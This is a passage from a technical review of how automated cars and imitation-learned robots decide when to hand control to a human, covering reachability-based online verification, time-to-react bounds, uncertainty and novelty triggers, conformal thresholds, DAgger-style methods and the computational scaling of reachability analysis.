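Other road users move too, so the failure set changes during the calculation. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) computes a set of possible future positions for each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian. If these sets included everything physically possible, the automated car could not pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might swerve. Koschi therefore leaves out movements that traffic rules forbid, such as driving backwards or changing into an oncoming lane. When someone breaks a rule, the system puts the corresponding movements back into that person's set. The aim is *legal safety*, meaning the car avoids collisions with everyone who obeys the rules.

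Set propagation must also cover road users that the sensors cannot detect. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) place an imaginary vehicle at each relevant edge of the sensors' view and give it a range of possible positions, directions and speeds. A car approaching a blind junction then has to plan for any vehicle that might come out of it.

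Online verification uses these sets to check the car's plans while it drives. In the version that Pek and colleagues and Koschi describe, each cycle runs as follows:

1. The ordinary motion planner proposes a trajectory for the next several seconds.
2. The safety layer keeps only the first short part of it and computes a fail-safe trajectory that continues from there to a safe state, such as a standstill away from the junction.
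3. It checks that the combined trajectory avoids every predicted set.
4. If the check succeeds, the car adopts the combined trajectory. If the check fails or no fail-safe trajectory exists, the car continues with the last combined trajectory that passed.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. After that, it either has a newly verified plan or is still following an old one, and both end in a safe stop. The old plan remains valid because the prediction behind it included everything other road users could legally do. Pek and colleagues store this plan in redundant memory so the car can still stop if the computer fails. Their check also covers how far the car might stray from its planned path because of sensor noise and disturbances.

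Orzechowski and colleagues want a car to follow its intended trajectory only as long as it can prove that this is safe, whereas an ordinary monitor lets the car continue until it detects a danger. A computer too slow to finish the proof in time can therefore trigger the fallback, just as a pedestrian can.

Koschi, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger and Matthias Althoff tested the method on traffic they had recorded from a BMW. In one scene, a pedestrian looking at his phone stepped into the road. The researchers had relaxed the rule against jaywalking when predicting his movements, so the first fail-safe trajectory already allowed for this. The next three plans failed the check, and the car slowed down along that trajectory for 1.8 seconds until a new plan passed. The method also kept the car safe when the researchers replaced the planner with one that ignored all other traffic. In the jaywalking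 scene, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner and 6.09 m/s with the ordinary one. But the people in the recording could not react to the simulated car, and the result in the jaywalking scene depended on someone deciding that the pedestrian might jaywalk.

The computations took 177 milliseconds on average. Work to run such checks on the processors in cars is unfinished. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor for an automotive processor that rejects physically infeasible plans and reports a fault if no plan arrives in time. Each evaluation took about 1.1 milliseconds, with little variation. A desktop computer was faster on average, but its slowest evaluation took longer than the automotive processor's, and the slowest evaluation matters more for a safety deadline. However, Moller and colleagues had to leave out the reachability-based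 collision check because the processor was too weak, and they had not finished the fallback.

Researchers continue to build on the approach. For example, *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions made by a language model and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

### Where a takeover request fits

Online verification works without a driver, so a designer who wants a driver as backup has to decide when to request a takeover. A request made when a check fails comes too late for the driver to do much. In Koschi's experiments, the car needed a new plan every 0.6 seconds, so a failed check would give a driver roughly that much notice before the fail-safe trajectory began. The average takeover time in the literature is 2.72 seconds. Many of these requests would also be false alarms. In the jaywalking scene, for example, the car had resumed its normal plan before an average driver would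 have touched the controls.

A takeover request makes more sense when the checks keep failing, such as when the car has stopped behind an obstruction and has no verified way around it. Because the car is stationary, the driver can take as long as necessary to take over.

At motorway roadworks, the car should request a takeover while it is still moving rather than stop first. If online verification of its plans continues while it waits, the car always has a way to stop, even if the driver never responds. This fits UN Regulation No. 157, which prescribes a request first and an automatic stop as backup.

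Propagated sets are harder to use for deciding when to send this early request. Over the common seven-second budget, even the mild ±2 m/s² acceleration range of the earlier example puts the front edge of a car's set 53 metres beyond where the car would be at a steady speed. Pek and colleagues warn that such sets can eventually block the whole drivable area, which is why their fail-safe trajectories are short. A trigger that required proof of safety for the driver's entire time budget would probably fire constantly in dense traffic.

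### When evasion becomes impossible

When a car is heading for a collision, the time left to act is shorter than the familiar time-to-collision, which is the time until impact if the car continues as it is. The time left to act is called the *time-to-react*, the longest time the car can continue on its current course and still have a collision-free trajectory.

Early methods calculated the time-to-react by trying a few manoeuvres, such as full braking, full steering and full acceleration, and taking the one that could start latest. These methods may miss an escape that starts even later, so they tend to underestimate the time available. In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff (2018) assume the car stays on course until a candidate moment. From there, they propagate the set of all states the car could reach, removing colliding states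 at each step. If the set is empty at the end of a three-second horizon, no escape exists from that moment.

A binary search finds the earliest moment for which the set becomes empty. It starts with the interval between now and the collision and tests the midpoint, then continues in the earlier half if the set is empty and in the later half otherwise. This works because a car that has no escape at one moment will have none later on the same course. With steps of a tenth of a second and a horizon of three seconds, the search needs at most five tests.

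Söntges and colleagues deliberately modeled the car as more agile than a real one, using a point that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² both along and across the road. The point's reachable set contains that of a more realistic car, so if the point cannot escape, a real car can't either. To see how tight the bound was, they also used a trajectory planner to search for the latest escape with the same model.

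| Scene | Speed | Upper bound on time-to-react | Latest escape the planner found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle on a two-lane road | 20 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Left turn at a junction | 7 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| T-junction with three other road users | 14 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

With time steps of 0.01 seconds, the gap in the first scene narrowed to 0.07 seconds (0.79 against 0.72). At the T-junction, the planner's best attempt starting from 0.4 seconds needed an acceleration of 10.9 m/s², which is above the model's limit. The bound is therefore close to the true value, at least in these three scenes.

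After the time given by the bound, evasion is impossible, but a driver may already have been unable to escape a moment earlier. In the first scene, the planner's trajectory at 0.7 seconds needed almost the full 10 m/s², which few drivers could produce on demand. An upper bound suits a system that softens unavoidable crashes, because such a system should intervene only once the driver has no way out, but it would be dangerously late as the deadline for a takeover request.

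The upper bound can still rule out a takeover request. If it is shorter than the time the driver needs to take over, a request cannot prevent the collision, so the automation should brake immediately. This is true of all three scenes in the table for a driver with an average takeover time. When other road users are moving, the conclusion depends on how the system predicts their movements. Söntges and colleagues remove every position that another vehicle might occupy, although each vehicle will end up in only one of them. An empty set then shows that no manoeuvre is safe against everything the other vehicles might do, but some manoeuvre may still avoid a collision with what they actually do.

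### The driver controllability set

A takeover trigger also needs evidence that the driver can handle the car at the moment of handover. Nilsson and colleagues' driver controllability set is meant to provide this evidence. It contains the vehicle states that a particular driver can handle. The idea grew out of *Safe Transitions to Manual Driving From Faulty Automated Driving System* (Nilsson, 2014), which studied automation failures in a driving simulator. Almost half of the drivers collided after the most critical failures, compared with about a third after a less critical one. Nilsson attributed some of the variation to differences between individuals and concluded that the handover rule should adapt to each driver. The car therefore keeps updating the set while the person is driving manually, and it allows a handover only if every state it could pass through during the transition is in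 the set.

In the earlier example, suppose the automation fails at 10 m/s, the acceleration could be anything within ±2 m/s² until the driver responds 2.72 seconds later, and the driver normally brakes no harder than 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car has travelled 36.5 metres and reached 15.9 m/s when the driver responds, and it needs another 42.3 metres to stop. The handover is therefore safe only if the road is clear for 79 metres. A prediction based on a steady 10 m/s would have given 44 metres. This calculation combines the first stage of the two-stage handover rule, using measured rather than assumed driver behaviour, with a forward calculation of the car's motion during the wait.

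For the rule to be safe, any error must make the car's set too large or the driver's set too small. A driver's set based on everyday driving is usually not too large.

But a driver who has just received a takeover request may not be paying attention, unlike someone already driving manually. A set of vehicle states that a driver handled well while driving manually doesn't account for this difference. Nilsson's own results suggest that it matters, because drivers coped better with a failure if the automation had controlled only the car's speed and left the steering to them. They were presumably no more skilled, but they had been more involved in driving. One remedy would be to shrink the set when the driver-monitoring system detects that the driver is looking away, so that the same speed and distance could count as safe for an attentive driver and unsafe for a distracted one.

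## How does learned uncertainty set the trigger?

Reachability analysis needs equations of motion and a failure set that a computer can check. For a robot arm that folds towels from camera images, engineers usually have neither. They often train such a robot by imitation learning, in which people demonstrate the task and a neural network, called the robot's *policy*, learns to output the action the demonstrator would have taken. The policy tends to fail in situations the demonstrations did not cover, so an obvious trigger for human takeover is a situation that looks unfamiliar.

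*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) starts from the premise that skilled demonstrators stay away from failure, so a state unlike any in their demonstrations is probably closer to failure. The policy's uncertainty can then serve as a proxy for the distance to failure. This trigger doesn't require a model of the dynamics, but its reliability depends on how well uncertainty predicts danger.

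### Disagreement among networks

The most widely used signal is disagreement within an ensemble of networks. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) train each network on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The networks learn to give nearly the same output where demonstrations are plentiful, but their outputs can differ where there are none, because no training data makes them agree.

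Suppose five networks each propose a steering angle in degrees, with positive angles to the right.

| Scene | Proposed angles | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar roadworks | −7, −2, 2, 7, 10 | 2.0 | 37.2 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. On the bend, the distances are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and their squares average 0.02. At the roadworks, the distances are 9, 4, 0, 5 and 8, and their squares average 37.2. The mean is 2 degrees in both scenes, so the average steering angle doesn't distinguish them. A trigger with a variance threshold of 1 would hand control to the human only at the roadworks.

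### Splitting the variance

Each network can also output a variance of its own, which describes how much demonstrators' steering varies in that scene. If network *k* outputs a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k², the variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = average of the σ_k² + variance of the μ_k

The average of the networks' own variances is the aleatoric part. The variance of their means is the epistemic part, since more data would pull the networks together. With a familiar bridge in gusty wind added to the example, the numbers might look like this:

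| Scene | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Familiar bridge, gusty wind | 9 | 0.02 | 9.02 |
| Unfamiliar roadworks | 4 | 37.2 | 41.2 |

A trigger that fires when total uncertainty exceeds 5 would hand control to the human needlessly on the bridge, but one based on the epistemic part would not.

The split is less clear in practice because the aleatoric part is itself a network output, so in an unfamiliar scene it is as unreliable as the steering angle. Menda and colleagues left the aleatoric part out of their experiments because networks that output a single action are easier to train and their outputs still differ in unfamiliar states.

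Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are large, so training several copies takes a lot of compute. Sampling several actions from one model takes little compute but mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, according to *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Its alternative is to make small changes to the model's weights and measure how much the resulting actions differ.

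### When several actions are right

An ensemble's variance can be high even in a familiar scene if the task has more than one good solution. Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of the road, and half the demonstrators passed it on the left and half on the right. Five networks might output steering angles of −10, −10, 10, 10 and 10 degrees. The variance is 96, far higher than at the unfamiliar roadworks, although the demonstrations covered this scene thoroughly. The average angle, 2 degrees, would steer the car almost straight into the obstacle.

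*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids this by using a diffusion policy. Engineers add random noise to demonstrated actions and train a network to remove it. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, which can produce a left turn or a right turn but rarely something in between. To decide whether to request help, the robot adds fresh noise to the action it has just generated and measures how badly the network removes it. This is the same loss used in training, and it is small if the observation and action resemble the training data. In most tasks, the robot requested help when the loss exceeded the 99th percentile of the losses on the training data, usually for two steps in a row.

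Lee and colleagues tested whether requests for help predicted failure by training policies that succeeded about half the time and running each for 100 simulated episodes without providing any help.

| Task | Diffusion loss: failures flagged | Diffusion loss: successes flagged | Ensemble: failures flagged | Ensemble: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
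| Pushing a block, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing a block, two experts | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% | 22% | 73% |

In the pushing task, one expert preferred to rotate the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The ensemble flagged almost every run when trained on one expert, but missed 71% of failures when trained on both. Lee and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's disagreement was already high throughout the training data, so unfamiliar states no longer stood out. Conflicting demonstrations can therefore cause missed failures as well as false alarms.

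### Novelty scores

A trigger can also measure how unusual the robot's situation is, instead of disagreement. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several such measures, each learned only from successful runs, on robot arms.

Their best score estimates density, meaning how common similar observations are in the training data. They train a network called a normalizing flow to reshape the training observations into a bell curve centred on zero. The score for a new observation is the squared distance between the network's output and zero. Another score, random network distillation, uses the training data to train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights. The trained network's error rises on unfamiliar inputs because it wasn't trained on them, and that error is the score. The simplest score groups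 the training observations into 64 clusters and measures a new observation's distance to the nearest cluster centre.

The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. Score spikes often coincided with visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. But Xu and colleagues noticed that the scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

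### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

All these signals are numbers without natural units, so someone has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out data so that a chosen error rate holds for new data of the same kind. With 99 calibration trajectories and an error rate of 5%, it works like this:

1. Record 99 successful trajectories that played no part in training.
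2. For each trajectory, note the highest score it reached at any moment, since a single crossing is enough to raise an alarm.
3. Sort the 99 peaks and compute the rank (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95, rounding up if necessary.
4. Use the 95th smallest peak as the threshold.

If a new successful trajectory is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which happens 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves the bound for robot trajectories and calls using peaks simple but conservative. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 recorded trajectories, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest recorded peak.

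This calculation uses no data from failures, so it can't limit how many failures the trigger misses. Randomly generated scores would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 5% of failures.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, show how large the gap can be. They tested monitors on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot. They calibrated each score below on 19 successful runs per task with a 5% error rate. The results are for a camera on the robot's wrist, except those for the policy ensemble, which doesn't use camera views separately.

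| Score | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit between what happened and a learned model | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Novelty of the observation (normalizing flow) | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| Random network distillation | 2.5% | 42.2% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 2.5% | 32.2% |
| Spread of the learned model's predictions | 0.0% | 4.1% |

The best and worst scores use the same world model, a network that predicts how the robot's view will change after its next few commands. The worst score measures how uncertain that prediction is. The best score is computed after the robot acts, and measures how poorly the outcome fits what the model has learned about successful runs. In these tasks, a poor fit was an excellent sign of failure, while uncertainty was a very poor one. The advantage depended on the camera's viewpoint, and with a fixed camera the best score detected only 46.2% of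 failures.

The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated a trigger on a robot folding a towel, then tested it with the towel already crumpled and an unfamiliar blue spatula next to it. When thresholds were calibrated only on familiar runs, most scores did worse in settings like this, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successes from the new setting helped, but a designer can't do that for a setting nobody has anticipated.

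Even a calibrated alarm does not measure how likely failure is. *LM-X* (2026) sets its threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate on successful runs and states that its uncertainty signals are not failure probabilities.

### Robots that request the human

Researchers developed many of these triggers to train robots more efficiently. In DAgger, the robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and engineers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes DAgger from human-gated methods, in which the expert decides when to take control, and robot-gated methods, in which the robot requests help. A takeover in such a system produces training data and can also prevent a failure, but the best moment for one purpose is not always the best for the other.

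EnsembleDAgger (2018) lets the policy act only if the ensemble's variance is low and its average action is close to the expert's. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the expert supplies an action at every time step, which removes the delay of a human decision. This is practical in training, but a takeover trigger is meant to call on the human only when needed, so a robot working alone can use only the variance test.

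Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum, with each set to let the policy act in the same share of states. The variance test kept the policy near states from the demonstrations. The test that compared the policy's action with the expert's also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where the two actions happened to match. They acknowledged one weakness of the variance test, "the conflation of safety and familiarity". Some tasks have bottlenecks where the expert must regularly pass close to failure, so the most dangerous states are also familiar.

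Hoque and colleagues addressed bottlenecks in ThriftyDAgger by adding an estimate of risk to the ensemble's novelty signal. A network learns a value *Q* that is 1 when the robot has reached its goal and otherwise satisfies

Q(s, a) = γ · expected Q(s′, a′),  with risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

where *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the robot's policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. The robot requests help if either novelty or risk is too high.

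This risk estimate is a learned reachability quantity. Like the discounted safety value function, it passes information about the future from each state back to the previous one. But it estimates the chance of reaching a goal under the robot's current policy, averaged over possible outcomes, whereas the safety value function is computed for the best control in the worst case. The discount also distorts the estimate. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is 50 steps from its goal and certain to reach it has a *Q* of 0.61, and therefore a "risk" of 0.39.

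Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds from a budget for human attention. With a budget of 1%, the robot requests help when its novelty or risk is in the top 1% of values seen so far. The budget controls how often the robot asks for help without limiting how much danger it accepts. The robot takes back control only once its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the human's, which helps prevent rapid switching.

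In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs without human help. A policy trained without the novelty signal succeeded in 49, as did one trained without the risk signal. With help available, the full trigger led to success in all 20 runs, compared with 18 without the risk signal and 12 without the novelty signal, so novelty is useful but not sufficient.

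ThriftyDAgger also reports a user study of its trigger, which is unusual in this literature. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times per session, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. SafeDAgger, an older trigger that predicts how far the robot's action differs from the human's, interrupted them 22.1 times, and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. Participants also found more matching pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger (33.0) than with SafeDAgger (17.7).

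*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the problem to 100 simulated robots that share a few human supervisors. Its best rule generally sends help first to robots that have already failed, then to uncertain ones, and then to those with a high learned risk of failing. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

A robot may have to fail many times before a learned risk estimate of this kind becomes reliable. *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (Oh and Matsubara, 2024) avoids this by observing how fast people move. Demonstrators slow down in tight spaces, so the method divides the ensemble's variance by a demonstrator's predicted speed. If people move at 10 cm/s in the open and 2 cm/s through a gap, the same variance counts five times as much in the gap.

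### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) question whether uncertainty is the right signal. They compared an ensemble's variance with an expert's interventions on two drives in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. At one point, a car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert judged intervention necessary, but the variance stayed below the threshold. At another, the policy was handling a curve well and the expert saw no need to intervene, but the variance was high enough to trigger a request.

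The danger was missed because variance is low in states that the policy meets often, even if its actions there are wrong. Every network in the ensemble can learn the same mistake. Two drives show that mismatches between variance and danger occur, but not how common they are.

Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns to predict when the expert would intervene:

1. The expert watches the first two drives and corrects the policy whenever its action differs too much from the expert's own.
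2. A network learns to score actions in the recorded states. The expert's action gets −1, and the policy's current action gets +1 if it still differs too much.
3. The network also learns to match each state's score to the highest score possible in the next state, multiplied by 0.99. This carries warnings backwards in time, so a state ten steps before a likely correction can score about 0.9.
4. The car requests the expert when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores its current policy gets in states it has driven through by itself. It resumes control once its action is close enough to the expert's.

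As the policy improves, fewer of its actions receive +1 and the scores fall. But the threshold is relative, so 5% of the recorded states always score above it. Requests become rarer only if the car now avoids those states.

Cai and colleagues trained policies on 50 maps and tested them without help on 50 others. Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time.

| Method | Success rate | Route completed | Training steps driven by the expert |
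|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 91% | 24% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 73% | 21% |
| Imitation without interaction | 33% | 62% | 100% |

AIM nearly matched the expert, which succeeded 84% of the time. Two human-gated methods, which required constant monitoring for the same 2,000 steps, reached 61% and 62%. AIM's advantage over ThriftyDAgger seems to have come from requesting help in better places rather than requesting less overall, since the expert drove a slightly larger share of the steps under AIM. On a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM requested help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps and not at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger requested help almost continuously along the straight at first and was still requesting it near the obstacles at the end.

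AIM also did better in the other experiments. In states where the expert braked or turned sharply, its policy matched the expert sooner than the policies trained with the uncertainty-based triggers. In a grid world where the agent has to find its way through a series of doors, AIM succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 38% for EnsembleDAgger. It also used fewer expert steps there, about 400 instead of 2,000.

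When Cai and colleagues removed step 3, which carries warnings backwards, AIM's success rate fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as the uncertainty-based methods. The trigger needed both to learn where the expert disagrees and to predict disagreement in advance, which it did with a backward calculation much like the one in reachability analysis.

However, the "human" in these experiments was a neural network, trained for 20 million steps, that intervened according to a fixed rule about how far two actions differed. AIM therefore learned to predict that rule, and real people may behave differently. *Q-OIL* (2026), which collected real human interventions, models the decision to step in using the robot's progress over time, because the current state alone does not determine when people intervene.

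A robot's action can also differ from an expert's without being dangerous. Hoque and colleagues had already pointed out that a large difference between two actions can be harmless when a gripper is moving through free space and serious when it is about to grasp something. The success rates show that AIM is better at choosing moments to learn from, but they do not directly measure how many crashes its requests would prevent after training.

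### Does being unsure mean being in danger?

The evidence against a general link between uncertainty and failure is fairly strong. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that successful runs of vision-language-action models can contain stretches of high uncertainty caused by harmless noise or small adjustments, while failing runs can look confident except for a brief spike near the start of the failure. A monitor that averages uncertainty over a whole run can miss that spike, so the proposed method keeps the highest value within a sliding window. This can't help when there is no spike, as with the turning car in MetaDrive, where the variance stayed low.

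Variance among the networks is a more reliable sign of risk when failures come mainly from unfamiliar situations and demonstrators can keep away from danger. The pendulum met both conditions, and variance worked well there. Variance is unreliable at a bottleneck or wherever all the networks share a mistake. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind may even make it less reliable, because the networks then agree more closely on the same wrong action.

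Triggers increasingly estimate something closer to failure itself. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) requests a takeover based on the robot's estimated progress on the task, regardless of the policy's uncertainty. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a separately trained uncertainty predictor worked better than the spread of the policy's own action distribution. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) trains a small network to decide when to call a human, rewarding it for reaching the destination and penalizing it for unnecessary requests. The network raised a navigation robot's success rate from 52% to 91%, with a simulated expert acting 30% of the time.

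Most of this work leaves out takeover time. In the card-game study, a robot that needed help waited for its supervisor, which a moving car can't do. The best surgical monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. If a person then took 2.72 seconds to take over, the average for drivers, their first deliberate input would come about 3.7 seconds into the failure. To be useful on the road, a learned score would have to rise several seconds before anything goes wrong, and designers would have to calibrate and test it on that lead time as well as on whether it eventually triggers an alarm.

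## How does each method scale with the number of state variables?

The braking car has two state variables, distance and speed, so the edge of its backward reachable tube is a curve that is easy to draw. Most real handovers involve more variables. Two cars meeting in a narrow street need ten if each has a position in two directions, a heading, a speed and a steering angle. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid becomes impractical beyond a handful of variables, and much of the later research is about which compromises make it possible to handle more.

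### What a grid costs

A grid solver stores one value for every combination of grid points. At 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, three variables need 10⁶ values, or 4 megabytes, and six need 10¹², or 4 terabytes. The two cars in the narrow street would need 400 million terabytes. Computing time grows in the same way, because the solver updates every value at every time step. A coarser grid can handle more variables, but 30 points spread over 100 metres of road are more than three metres apart, which is a large gap for a trigger that has to fire at 25 metres.

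The calculation can take hours, so a car that looks up stored values relies on old assumptions, and the road may have become wet since then. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) present a solver for graphics processors (GPUs) that is fast enough to recompute the tube while the robot moves. They ran it on a workstation card, the NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, and on the Jetson AGX Thor, a smaller computer made for robots.

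| Problem | Variables | Points per variable | Updates per second, workstation | Updates per second, Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in a steady wind | 2 | 200 | 147 | 54 |
| Pursuit between two aircraft | 3 | 51 | 112 | 35 |
| Pursuit between two aircraft | 3 | 101 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Pursuit between two vehicles | 4 | 31 | 61 | 19 |
| Pursuit between two vehicles | 4 | 51 | 4.5 | – |

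With four variables, going from 31 to 51 grid points per variable multiplies the total number of points by about 7 and the computing time by 13.5, since a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. At the same speed per grid point, a fifth variable would take the 31-point calculation from 16 milliseconds to about half a second, and a sixth would take it to 16 seconds. Weekly and Bayen accept this limit ("we only move the constants") and recommend other methods for more than four variables.

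Within that limit, the speed is useful for a takeover trigger because a car that detects a loss of grip could recompute its tube and request a takeover earlier. Weekly and Bayen propose this use but have not tested it. Their demonstration sent six simulated quadcopters to fires in shifting wind, and the Jetson drew about 31 watts during the calculations. They still want a comparison between a robot with a recomputed tube and the same robot with a stored one.

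### Splitting the system into parts

Some systems can be split into smaller ones. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of its *x* position, *y* position and heading. The heading affects how *x* and *y* change, but *x* and *y* do not affect each other. The three-variable problem therefore splits into two problems with two variables each, (*x*, heading) and (*y*, heading).

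Suppose the car has to avoid a square obstacle. It hits the obstacle only if *x* and *y* are both within the obstacle's range at the same moment, so it is safe if it can keep either one out of range. Chen and colleagues prove that a state leads to a collision at a given moment exactly when the collision is unavoidable in both of the smaller problems, one for *x* and one for *y*. With 251 points per variable, the full calculation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable.

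The split can fail when the car has to avoid two things at once. For example, the car may be able to avoid a wall only by turning left and a parked van only by turning right. Each small problem has a solution, but the car can't turn both ways, so it will hit the wall or the van. A trigger that combined the two answers would miss this danger. The split stays exact in such cases only if the parts have separate controls.

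Two further conditions matter for a trigger:

- **Timing.** The tube covers a whole period, and a car can be level with the obstacle in *x* at one moment and in *y* at another without touching it. Simply overlapping two small tubes would count this as a collision. Chen and colleagues instead combine the sets for each moment and then merge the results, which is exact as long as none of the combined sets is empty.
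- **Disturbances.** If the same gust affects both parts, each small calculation assumes its own worst gust, although the real car meets only one. For the square obstacle, the combined set can then be too large, which causes false alarms but does not hide a danger.

Decomposition made it possible to analyse a quadrotor with ten state variables, far more than a full grid can handle. If a system does not split cleanly, engineers can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in the other. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a way to trade accuracy for computing time while still erring on the safe side. They also describe the generalised Hopf formula, a method for linear systems that finds the value at a single state by optimisation, without a grid. This suits a trigger well, because it only needs the value at the system's current state.

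### Why set propagation scales better

Set propagation needs no grid. To move a zonotope in *n* variables forward one step, the computer multiplies each generator by an *n* × *n* matrix, which takes n² multiplications per generator. If the number of generators is proportional to *n*, the total is proportional to n³, so doubling the number of variables requires eight times as many multiplications. On a grid, doubling the number of variables squares the number of points.

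*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2025) uses the same operations to work backwards from failure. For a single moment, it enlarges the failure set by all the possible effects of the disturbance, shrinks it by all those of the control, and carries the result back in time. Suppose an object on a line fails if it ends up between −5 and 5. The control can shift it by up to 2 in either direction and the disturbance by up to 1. Enlarging the failure set gives −6 to 6, and shrinking that gives −4 to 4. From 4.5, the control can move the object to 6.5 and the disturbance can push it back only to 5.5, so it escapes. From 3.5, the control can move it only to 5.5, and the disturbance can push it back to 4.5, inside the failure set.

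On a pursuit problem with four variables, their method computed an over-approximation of the tube in 0.11 seconds. On the same six-core processor, an ordinary grid solver took 2.4 seconds with 15 grid points per variable and 197 seconds with 35. A GPU solver like Weekly and Bayen's might close that gap for problems with four variables, but not for problems with forty.

Wetzlinger and Althoff tested how the method scales on a line of trucks with three variables per truck, looking two seconds ahead and limiting computing time to 100 seconds. They computed the unavoidable-failure set at a single moment for 667 trucks, or 2,001 variables, in 84 seconds. Halving the number of variables cut the time to 11 seconds, close to the predicted factor of eight. Computing the tube took 70 seconds with 99 variables and did not finish within the limit with 150. Since a trigger needs the tube, 99 is the more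 relevant figure.

All of this depends on the equations being linear. In a linear system, a zonotope stays a zonotope, however far ahead the set is computed. Steering makes a car's equations nonlinear and bends the set, which added an error of 20 centimetres in the earlier example, where the car's heading was uncertain by 0.2 radians. Halving the uncertainty reduces the error to 5 centimetres, so splitting the set into smaller pieces works well for one variable. But halving the range of each of ten variables produces 1,024 pieces, so the amount of computation again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

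The computation also grows when the system is hybrid, meaning that it switches between different equations. For example, a tyre follows one set of equations when it grips and another when it slides. If some states in the set have crossed the point where the tyre starts to slide and others have not, the computer has to follow the two groups separately. Twenty such switches could produce about a million groups. Merging groups keeps the number down but adds states that the system cannot reach, which causes false alarms.

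### Learned value functions

A neural network can store an approximate value function in a fixed amount of memory, whatever the number of state variables. There are two established ways to train such a network.

The first approach is reinforcement learning with the discounted safety Bellman equation. To allow for disturbances, a second player learns to cause failure while the controller learns to prevent it.

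DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, instead trains the network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. It measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at randomly chosen states and times, then adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. Training requires no recorded data or known solutions.

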